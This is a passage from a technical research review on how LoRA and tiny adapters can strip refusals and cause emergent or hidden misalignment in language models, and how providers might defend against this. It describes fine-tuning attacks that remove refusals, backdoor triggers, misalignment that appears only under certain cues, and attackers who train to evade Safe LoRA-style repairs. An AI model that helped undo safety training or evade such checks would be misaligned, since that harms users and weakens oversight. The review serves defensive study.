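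A direction is sufficient if moving a particular model along it produces the behaviour. It controls alignment only if misalignment depends on it regardless of the training data and removing it restores good behaviour. The rank-one adapters and the steering experiments show that one direction at a layer can be sufficient in some models. They don't show that such a direction controls alignment, and the failed removal in Olmo and the partial reversal in the synthetic models are evidence against it. Even the persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B accounted for only a small part of what rank-one adapters changed.

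Refusal comes closer to having a controlling direction within a single model, but there too the direction depends on the model.

The worked example shows how several unrelated directions can each be sufficient. If we keep a but replace b = (−2, 1) with (−1, −2), the input (3, 4) becomes (−2, −6) instead of (−7, 9), and its first number again becomes zero at the next step. Both adapters erase the same signal, even though their output directions are perpendicular (cosine zero). Blocking (−2, 1) would stop the first adapter but have no effect on the second.

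## What a small parameter budget does and does not limit

Limiting how many parameters a customer can train looks more promising than blocking directions one at a time, because a developer can set a limit without knowing which directions are dangerous. A few parameters can store only a little information, and the argument for a limit assumes that changing a model's values takes a lot, because values affect the model's answers on every subject. If so, a customer who can train only a few parameters might teach the model a house style or a narrow task, but couldn't change its values.

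The premise about storage is correct, but the one about values is doubtful because the model may already be capable of the behaviour the update brings out.

### How much an update can store

An update that trains k parameters and stores each one in b bits can produce at most 2^(kb) different models, so it holds at most kb bits of information. Morris and colleagues trained as few as 13 parameters at 16 bits each, which is 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

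An arbitrary six-digit code takes about 19.9 bits, so 208 bits can store at most ten such codes. No training method can get around this limit, because there are more possible lists of eleven codes than possible updates. At least two lists would have to share an update, and the model couldn't reproduce both.

The limit is much looser for ordinary adapters, even at rank one. A rank-one adapter on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can store up to 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes, enough for several pages of plain text. Rank-one adapters on every matrix of Qwen2.5-7B can together store about 5 megabytes, enough for several novels. Training probably uses far less than these maximums.

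The calculation also assumes that the customer cannot choose the frozen parts of the adapter. A customer who can choose them can store information in them. Even a choice among four billion random seeds adds about 32 bits.

### Selecting a behaviour the model already has

The storage limit restricts how many different models an update can produce, but not how much they can differ from the original. For example, a single bit is enough to switch between two models that behave in opposite ways on every question.

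A prompt can change a model's behaviour broadly with very little information. The instruction "Answer everything in verse" takes up 26 bytes as plain text, the same as the 13 trained parameters, and it can change every answer a capable chat model gives. It contains nothing about metre or rhyme, which the model learned in pretraining. A prompt isn't a weight update, and training may not find an equally compact update that does the same thing. But the amount of information is clearly not the obstacle when the model already has the behaviour.

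A very small adapter can probably make a model comply with harmful requests, because safety training doesn't necessarily erase what the model knows. Rank-one adapters can teach a model to refuse, which also suggests that choosing between refusing and complying takes little capacity. But a 26-byte update can't teach a model a long technical procedure that it doesn't know, so a tight budget does protect against that.

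Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, draw a similar distinction for reasoning. They trained LoRA adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Their best version solved 13 of 30 math competition problems, compared with 7 for the original model, and cost about $9 to train and evaluate. They hypothesise that the adapters quickly learned the format of successful reasoning while leaving the model's knowledge mostly intact. The result fits this hypothesis but doesn't test it directly, and a gain of six problems is small given that they chose the best of several saved versions.

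### Training a model with 13 parameters

Ordinary LoRA can't shrink to 13 parameters, because even at rank one it trains a full row and a full column for each matrix. Morris and colleagues got around this limit with TinyLoRA, which builds on an earlier method, LoRA-XS.

Both methods start with the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by strength. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest pieces and trains only a small r by r matrix R that recombines them:

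W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

V contains the input directions of the chosen pieces, U their output directions, and Σ their strengths. All three stay frozen. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments, so R had only four entries.

TinyLoRA replaces R with a mixture of fixed random matrices:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u

Training changes only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. If all the adapted matrices share them, the whole adapter has u trained parameters. With u = 1, the single number scales a fixed change to each adapted matrix, and that change differs from matrix to matrix. So an adapter with very few parameters can still change every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, it can make a change of up to rank two in each of the 196 matrices.

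Morris and colleagues mostly trained these adapters with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and training made the ones with correct final answers more probable. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% after training 13 parameters and 95% after training 120. With supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers of parameters, it scored 83% and 84%.

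One proposed explanation for the gap is that the methods require the model to absorb different amounts of information. Marking a solution right or wrong provides at most one bit, and that bit is relevant to the task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every word of an example solution, including wording that doesn't affect the answer, and a very small adapter can't store all that detail.

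They also tried seven learning rates and kept the best one for each adapter size, which makes the comparison between sizes more reliable. *Learning Rate Matters* reports that 46 of 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants used a fixed learning rate instead. In its own experiments, the variants' best scores were within one or two percent of each other once the rate was tuned for each variant.

It's unclear how much training 13 parameters improved the GSM8K score. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, which would make the improvement 15 points. The main results table lists 88.2%, which would make it only 3.6 points, and gives 76.0% as the starting score of a smaller model with three billion parameters. If 88.2% is right, supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters lowered the model's score. The table's scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from other researchers,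 so differences in testing may also have affected the comparison.

The harder tests leave more room for improvement. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on a set of harder problems.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
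| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, and that the smallest updates improved only the larger models. They expect that a handful of parameters may be enough to train models with trillions of weights for many tasks. If safety training behaves the same way, a fixed cap on trained parameters would protect larger models less. But they tested only mathematics and warn that the findings may not carry over to other subjects.

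Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would fit the idea that the smallest updates select an ability the model already has.

### Searching a space of a few numbers

A very small budget could make a model easier to change, because people can search for good values by trial and error when there are only a few numbers to set. Kulkarni and colleagues did this with their own version of TinyLoRA, using a form of Bayesian optimisation. Their method tries one setting of the numbers, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses all the results so far to choose the next setting. It doesn't need to calculate how each number affects the model's errors, so it takes no more memory than running the model.

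The researchers compared the search with reinforcement learning on ten models. On MATH-500, the search improved the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 5.8 points with one parameter, 7.1 with two and 10.3 with four. Reinforcement learning improved it by 4.8, 2.2 and 6.9 points, respectively. Across all the experiments, the search used about 30% of the computation that reinforcement learning needed for training.

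The advantage had disappeared on this model by eight parameters, and with 64 or 256 parameters the search did worse than reinforcement learning on the 7B Qwen models. Reinforcement learning with 256 parameters improved the score by 16.9 points, much less than the 28.5 points from a full rank-32 LoRA adapter, which trained 81 million parameters.

The scores of most other models changed little. Reinforcement learning with four or fewer parameters moved those of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points, and the search did about as well.

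Morris and colleagues reported that training 13 parameters improved the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B by ten points, but some of that gain may reflect how the model was prompted and tested. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the same model had little left to gain, with LoRA improving its MATH-500 score by only 2.9 points. The two groups used different prompts and adapters, and Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, about a third of the length that Morris and colleagues allowed when training on harder problems.

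### Safety tests below the size of a rank-one adapter

Neither of these TinyLoRA studies measured refusals or misalignment, so they don't establish that 13 parameters can undo safety training. It seems possible, because the model can already both refuse and comply, and the adapter would only have to change which it does. But TinyLoRA can change a model only through fixed, randomly chosen combinations of changes, and possibly none of those affects refusals much. In addition, most experiments that removed refusals or caused emergent misalignment used supervised fine-tuning, which worked poorly with so few parameters.

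The closest evidence comes from steering vectors. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that a rank-one adapter is in effect a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. A fixed vector doesn't have that dependence, so it needs only the adapter's column. For activations of length 4,096, the vector has 4,096 entries, half as many as a rank-one adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

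*One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes a steering vector optimised to make a model write one piece of harmful code in response to a single training example. Adding the vector while the model answered unrelated open questions made harmful answers more likely. Researchers have used the same approach to suppress refusals, and vectors optimised on one request also worked on others. So neither broad misalignment nor the suppression of refusals requires even a rank-one adapter.

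A fixed vector may still do less than an adapter, as it did in the single-layer experiments in *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*. Steering vectors are also far larger than the smallest TinyLoRA adapters. At 16 bits per entry, a vector of length 4,096 can store 315 times as much information as a 13-parameter adapter.

Other methods that train few parameters give mixed results. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the number of parameters Prompt-Tuning trains is usually less than 0.01% of the model's total, compared with 0.03% for rank-one adapters on every matrix of Qwen2.5-7B. When Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, Prompt-Tuning reduced safety in seven of 11 categories of harmful request. P-Tuning, a related method, reduced it in all 11. LoRA and IA3 each improved safety in six categories, even though IA3 also trains fewer parameters than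 LoRA.

Qi and colleagues earlier compared LoRA with prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter, two other methods that train few parameters. The amount of harm varied, but all three weakened safety in similar ways.

### Forgetting under LoRA

Research on forgetting provides better support for small budgets. Many researchers expect that training fewer parameters keeps a model closer to its original behaviour. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested this by training Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using either full fine-tuning or adapters of rank 16, 64 or 256. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

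After training on programming questions with answers, the average was 50.9% with rank-64 adapters and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. LoRA also preserved the old abilities better than weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning. Higher-rank adapters generally learned more and forgot more. In mathematics, rank-256 adapters preserved the old abilities only slightly better than full fine-tuning, with an average of 56.7% compared with 55.9%.

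Low ranks also limited what the models learned. After four passes through the programming data, the rank-16 model solved 35.8% of the test problems and the rank-256 model solved 49.8%, which matched the best result from full fine-tuning. The cheap removal of refusals from Llama 2-Chat suggests that removing refusals is much easier to learn than programming, so a low rank is less likely to get in the way.

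The results from Biderman and colleagues are good evidence that LoRA can preserve a model's abilities, but a model can keep its abilities and still lose its refusals. When Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals, its score on HellaSwag, one of the three tests that Biderman and colleagues used, rose slightly, so by that measure the model had forgotten nothing. Forgetting is also a side effect of learning something else, whereas people who want to remove refusals train the model directly to stop refusing. And a lower rank doesn't always mean fewer side effects, since the lowest-rank adapters in the insecure-code experiments caused the most misalignment.

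The smallest adapters that Biderman and colleagues compared had about 40 million parameters, so their results are weak evidence about adapters with a few thousand.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed part of the finding. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both learned the new task equally well, so its advantage isn't just a result of learning less. But LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at large learning rates. At the same ranks, two ways of setting α also led to very different amounts of forgetting, despite equally good performance on the new task.

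"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" traced much of the forgetting to intruder dimensions, which are directions in a fine-tuned weight matrix that are unlike any of the main directions in the original matrix. LoRA tends to make these directions strong. In one Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. The adapter's rank was 256 throughout, so the strength of these directions affected forgetting without any change in rank.

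Other comparisons don't consistently favour LoRA. *Least but not Last* (2026) reported a forgetting score of 6.62 for LoRA and 5.30 for full fine-tuning on one task, but 0.43 for LoRA and 2.69 for full fine-tuning on another. On the first task, other low-rank methods scored from about 2 to 48. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA still substantially reduced the original abilities, and that adding a penalty on changes to the weights recovered about four percentage points.

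### A low rank allows a large change

A common way to measure the size of a matrix is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the row a and the column b both have length one, the rank-one matrix

s · baᵀ

has norm s. The number s can be as large as the number format allows, and the rank is still one.

Limiting the rank of a weight change does not limit its size. For example, adding 0.01 to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is a change of rank 4,096, but its Frobenius norm is only 0.64. A rank-one cap would forbid that change but allow a rank-one change with a norm of 64, which is a hundred times as large.

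Limiting the number of bits in an adapter doesn't limit how much it can change the model's weights, because a single 16-bit number can be in the tens of thousands. Thirteen such numbers can therefore specify a small change or a very large one.

A low-rank change may start to cause forgetting once it passes a certain size. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analyzed a simplified mathematical model of attention. Their analysis suggests that the model shifts from remembering to forgetting as the norm of the change grows, and that a second transition depends on the number of layers. They found similar trends in real models, but the theory doesn't cover refusals. A cap on the norm would directly limit the size of a change, but nobody has shown how small the cap must be to protect safety training while still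 allowing useful learning. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values also stopped the model from learning its task.

### Many small updates can add up

If a customer can merge one adapter into the model and then train another, a limit on each update doesn't limit their combined change. For example, one rank-one update could add 1 to the top-left entry of a two-by-two matrix, and a second could add 1 to the bottom-right entry. Their sum is the identity matrix, which has rank two.

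Merging 1,000 rank-one updates can produce a change of rank 1,000 if their rows are linearly independent and their columns are too. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, these updates would have about 8.2 million trained parameters in total, nearly half the number of weights in the matrix. With 4,096 rank-one updates, any change to the matrix is possible.

Limits on the storage and norm of each update also add up over many updates. A thousand updates of 208 bits can store 208,000 bits. If each update has a norm of at most c, a thousand rank-one updates in the same direction can reach a norm of 1,000c. Their combined rank is still one, so checking the rank of the merged change would not detect the growth in norm.

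Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six text-classification tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but the LoRA models then lost performance on earlier tasks faster. The lowest ranks did worst, and each task added more intruder dimensions. The experiment shows that LoRA's advantage after one round of training can reverse after several. RoBERTa-base isn't trained to refuse requests, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a chat model's safety training would weaken.

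A budget limits the total change only if the developer compares each new version with the original safety-trained model rather than with the previous version.

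## Safeguards for adapters beyond limiting their size

How much a safeguard can do depends on who runs the training. People who have downloaded a model's weights can train them however they like, so they don't have to keep to a budget, use an approved method or pass a test. Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals this way, and only a defence that Meta had built into the weights before release could have hindered them.

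A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service supplies the data, but the provider runs the training. The provider can therefore inspect the data, choose which weights may change, alter the training method, correct the finished adapter, test it and refuse to serve it. The experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show what customers could do through OpenAI's hosted service at the time, but not how much a stricter provider could have prevented.

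A developer updating its own model has the same powers but doesn't want to remove refusals, so its main risk is accidental drift. The best evidence on drift comes from the larger studies of harmless fine-tuning, which mostly found small losses of safety. A safeguard that is good enough for this developer can still fail against a customer who tries to defeat it.

### Freezing the layers involved in refusal

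A provider could prevent customers from adapting the layers that matter for refusals. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on six chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They first trained rank-16 adapters on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, which removed nearly all refusals.

To find the damage, they ran each altered model alongside its original and replaced the altered model's activations at one layer with the original's, at every token. Replacing activations in early layers had little effect, but doing so at or beyond a certain depth restored the refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B this depth was about halfway through the 32 layers. The later layers could evidently still produce refusals from undamaged input, so the layers up to that depth looked like the ones to protect.

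Lee and colleagues froze those layers and repeated the training. With 100 harmful examples, all six models again almost completely stopped refusing, because training changed the later layers instead. In Llama, the depth at which refusals could be recovered moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Even when training could change only the last one or two layers, four of the six models refused at most 13% of harmful requests. The other two, both from the OLMo family, refused between 33% and 96%.

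Freezing did help somewhat in OLMo-2-13B, where Llama Guard rated 23% to 63% of the answers as unsafe across three runs, compared with 89% to 95% without freezing. Many of the remaining answers were safe responses rather than refusals, often with a legal or ethical warning.

Freezing also helped when only a few of the training examples were harmful. With 5 harmful examples among 100, the partly frozen Llama model still learned its task and refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. With 15, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, but a customer who wants to remove refusals can add more harmful examples.

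### Correcting an adapter after training

A provider can also let training run normally and then edit the adapter. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, do this by comparing the chat model with its pretrained-only counterpart. For each adapted weight matrix, they compute

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The columns of V span the output directions that the developer's alignment training changed. Hsu and colleagues assume that an adapter is safer if its update, ΔW, lies in these directions. They build a matrix C from V and compare ΔW with CΔW. If the cosine similarity is below a chosen threshold, they replace ΔW with CΔW. This requires no training or data.

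The exact projection is C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but their main results use a version that is about 250 times faster to compute:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the norm of V. This version also rescales the update. Suppose V has 0.3 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that its norm is 0.5. Then C has 0.18 and 0.32 on its diagonal, and an update that would have added (1, 1) to the output adds (0.18, 0.32) instead. The exact projection would leave this update alone, because V already covers both directions. Some of Safe LoRA's benefit may therefore come from making the adapter weaker.

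In the original experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 95.8% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples. Safe LoRA reduced this to 3.0%, the same as before training, but a provider could have got the same result by discarding the adapter. A better test mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Safe LoRA cut the rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the model's summarising score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. When the model was trained on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, Safe LoRA cut the rate from 86.7% to 6.7%.

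The best share of layers to correct ranged from about 11% in Llama-2 to 35% in Llama-3. Hsu and colleagues warned that attackers who know the method might find a way around it.

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) compared Safe LoRA with several alternatives. SPLoRA removes the adapter's updates in layers that seem likely to harm safety, SaLoRA adds a fixed safety module, and AlignGuard penalises drift during training. RESTA adds a vector representing safety back into the model's weights.

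Their own method, CSULoRA, uses the same matrix V as Safe LoRA but checks both the input and the output directions of an update. It keeps the part that lies within the alignment directions on both sides, and multiplies each other part by

1 / (1 + λ)

where λ is the squared size of that part relative to the part it keeps, plus a small constant share of the whole update. If the entire update falls into one part outside the alignment directions, λ is 20 and the update shrinks to about 5% of its size.

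The training data for the rank-16 adapters contained 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. In the table, "harmful" is the share of AdvBench requests that the model did not refuse, and "task" is its score for following instructions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, harmful | Llama-3.2-3B, task | Gemma-3-4B, harmful | Gemma-3-4B, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
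| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SPLoRA | 52.3% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 86.8% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| AlignGuard | 71.5% | 81.8% | 49.2% | 84.4% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma and failed on Llama. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran it at its default threshold, so a threshold tuned for Llama might have done better, but a provider would need to know in advance to tune it. RESTA restored refusals but erased everything the model had learned from fine-tuning and left it worse than before. CSULoRA did best on both models, though its designers ran the comparison and used one random seed.

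Safe LoRA had mixed success against backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Safe LoRA lowered the backdoor's success rate in four of five models, but the rate stayed high in every model except Qwen. The paper also found that Safe LoRA never made safety worse. Antidote, a method that deletes selected weights, raised one Llama model's rate of harmful responses to ordinary prompts from 4% to 88%.

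These methods do worse against someone who designs the training to get past them. Lee and colleagues compared a projection like Safe LoRA's with shrinking the adapter by a matching amount. The projection restored more refusals after ordinary harmful training, but was no better than shrinking when the attacker had prepared for a defence. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which repairs backdoored adapters, was also less effective when the attacker trained against it, though it still gave some protection. One type of backdoor still succeeded a little over half the time even when the attacker hadn't trained against the repair.

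### Changing what the adapter learns

Emergent misalignment calls for different safeguards, because the customer may want a narrow skill and also get broad misbehaviour. One safeguard, inoculation, adds a prompt to the training examples to account for the bad behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt used a prompt that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user had requested. Training can then fit the examples without changing how the model behaves when nobody has asked for insecure code.

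With rank-32 adapters on the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, inoculation cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0%. None of the 800 answers was misaligned, but the true rate could still be about 0.5%. In the pretrained-only version, the rate fell from 4.3% to 1.0%. The chat model also wrote coherent code more often, and the share of its code that was insecure fell from about 28% to 10%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the misalignment rate varies a lot between runs, but chance is a less likely explanation because the rate fell in both versions.

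Inoculation can leave misalignment that the standard questions miss. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on models trained on insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, or obvious lies. In all three cases the models looked aligned without a special prompt, but the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back. So did harmless prompts with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers and including reasoning in the training examples each reduced the problem, but neither removed it. These results matter in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models.

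Another approach acts on the persona direction during training. Drake and Eberstadt removed the component along this direction from the model's activations at every training step, then tested the model without the removal. This reduced misaligned answers to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead. The model's tendency to write insecure code was roughly the same as the control's. This experiment also had only one run per condition.

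Casademunt and colleagues had already developed a method of this kind in 2025, called concept-ablation fine-tuning. They use interpretability tools to find meaningful directions in a model's activations, then remove the unwanted ones during training. Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The Mistral result makes it less likely that the method depends on some peculiarity of Qwen.

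However, subtracting the persona direction during training can make a model more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while subtracting the direction from its activations. When they tested the model without the subtraction, misaligned answers had risen from about 24% to about 50%. The increase appeared in all three training runs. Subtracting a random direction resulted in a rate between 15.5% and 19.4%, no higher than in ordinary training.

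Preventive steering adds the unwanted persona direction to the model's activations during training. This can reduce misalignment because the weights then need to supply less of that direction themselves. Suppose the harmful examples are easiest to reproduce when the activation along the direction is 3. If the training procedure adds 2, the weights need to supply only 1. If it subtracts 2, the weights have to supply 5, and 5 is what remains when the subtraction stops. Removing the component completely during training keeps the activation at zero whatever the weights supply, so a larger contribution from the weights doesn't help the model reproduce the examples.

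Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction helps with covert training sets but can be counterproductive with overt ones. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because the intervention differed too. They removed the component along that direction in a 32-billion-parameter model with adapters trained on insecure code, but subtracted a fixed amount in a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical advice. That difference alone might explain the reversal.

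*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five safeguards that the provider of a fine-tuning service could use. The safeguards are meant to prevent broad misalignment while still letting customers teach models harmless tasks and narrow, unusual behaviour.

One safeguard penalises the model for drifting from the original model's predictions:

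total loss = training loss + λ · D

Here D measures how far the two models' predictions differ on the training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty prevented misalignment but interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that required the model to behave very differently from before. Preventive steering worked in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning at all. Inoculation worked well at 32 billion parameters and less well at 7 billion.

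The best overall method mixed carefully chosen harmless examples into the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues measured how poorly each example's answer is predicted by the aligned model, L_al, and by deliberately misaligned models, L_mis. They then chose the examples with the highest scores on

(L_mis − L_al) / L_al

An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores 0.5. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the model less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out. Choosing examples at random prevented less misalignment and damaged coherence more than choosing them by score.

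Mixing in harmless data left hidden misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. Kaczér and colleagues measured misalignment with general questions, so the success of their selection method doesn't rule out hidden misalignment.

### Screening an adapter's weights

Someone who downloads an adapter from a public collection often can't see its training data, but can inspect its weights. One idea is to look for an unusual pattern in the strengths of the adapter's directions. *SKIN-DEEP* instead scores a chat model's fragility before anyone fine-tunes it.

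Lee and colleagues first tested whether deleting an adapter's two strongest directions would repair the model. After short training runs with adapters on the attention matrices alone, this deletion brought refusal rates back to between 76% and 100% on four models. Deleting two random directions never brought them above 26%. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, deleting the strongest directions recovered about three quarters of the original refusal rate when the adapters covered every kind of matrix, and about a third after longer training. It recovered none of the original rate when the attacker spread the update evenly over all the available directions.

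They then built a detector to warn when this repair would fail. It measured how evenly each adapter's update was spread over its directions. They calibrated it on 75 harmless adapters for Llama-3.1-8B to wrongly flag about 5% of them. The deliberately spread update stood out clearly on this measure, but the detector caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary harmful training.

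Neither technique helps much against a rank-one adapter. The update to each matrix has only one direction, so deleting the strongest direction deletes the whole update, and there is no spread to measure. A detector would have to use something else, such as the size of the update or how it compares across layers.

### Testing after every update

Since weights are hard to interpret, a developer also needs to test how the model behaves after each update. A good test includes both harmful requests and open-ended questions, because a model can fail one and pass the other. It should also count refusals and harmful answers separately. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of identifying harmful answers, treating every non-refusal as harmful and using Llama Guard. The results differed for 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests. In 92% of these cases, the model hadn't refused but Llama Guard classified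 the answer as safe.

Standard questions can still give a misleadingly good result. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on bad medical advice, with no harmless examples. Every training request included an instruction to put the answer between two tags. Saxena then asked the eight standard questions with and without that instruction.

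| Model | Misaligned, without the instruction | Misaligned, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

A tester who asked only the standard questions would have concluded that these models were fine. To find the problem, a tester needs to guess the kind of instruction, but not its exact wording. In a related test on Qwen, the exact wording produced misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, and two rephrased versions did so 11.2% and 10.0% of the time.

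Saxena concludes that a model doesn't need a mixture of harmful and harmless examples to confine its misbehaviour to one context. This is true of the fine-tuning data, but all three models were chat models that had already learned to behave well on requests without the instruction, so their earlier training may have supplied the harmless examples.

The separation was weaker for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, the models gave 6% to 16% misaligned answers without the instruction and 21% to 40% with it. After training on dangerous sports advice, they gave 1% to 3% without it and 9% to 26% with it. Saxena says he sampled 400 answers for each condition, but all 12 rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests samples of 80. Each sports result without the instruction would then come from only one or two misaligned answers.

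The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

A provider who can see the training data can find such problems more easily by adding phrases, formats and subjects from the data to its test questions. Someone who downloads an adapter from a stranger cannot do this, so a clean result shows only that the adapter behaved well on the prompts they tried.

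### Detaching the adapter

If a test finds a problem, switching off the adapter restores the original model exactly, as long as no one has merged the adapter into the model. This is a clear advantage over full fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues also switch the adapter off during training to get the original model's predictions without storing a second copy.

Developers can also test an adapter by asking the model the same questions with the adapter on and off. Any difference beyond ordinary sampling variation must come from the adapter.

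An adapter can't be detached once it has been merged into the weights. The developer can restore a saved copy of the original weights or, if it kept the adapter, subtract it, though rounding may leave small errors. To undo several successive merges, it needs the original weights or every merged adapter. Detaching an adapter also removes any useful skill the adapter taught, and it protects only a model that the developer controls, since someone with a copy of the weights and the adapter can keep using both.

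### Tamper-resistant open weights

Lee and colleagues describe several attempts to make the safety training of openly released models harder to undo. Representation Noising, from 2024, is meant to remove the information a model would need to produce harmful answers from every layer. Booster, from 2025, changes the original safety training so that later harmful examples do less damage. TAR, also from 2025, trains safeguards to survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

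A safeguard that survives hundreds of fine-tuning steps would make an attack harder, but this is much weaker than the guarantee Lermen and colleagues had in mind, that a model would resist any harmful fine-tuning up to a certain rank. Someone who holds the weights can train for longer, choose different layers or try another method. The failures of layer freezing and adapter repair suggest that such changes matter, although Lee and colleagues didn't test the tamper-resistance methods.

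Teaching safety earlier looks more promising against accidental drift. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on safety and general reasoning together, between pretraining and the usual chat training. For each prompt, the model wrote out the user's goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering, then trained on those texts. This lowered the average success rate of harmful requests from 30.4% to 8.4% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 25.4% to 4.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The models also scored higher on tests of general ability.

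Most of the gain from safety mid-training survived later fine-tuning on general data with no safety examples and reinforcement learning with no reward for safety. A developer updating its own model would want this. But training on general data doesn't push a model to comply with harmful requests, so the result isn't evidence that safety mid-training would stop someone who trains a model to comply.
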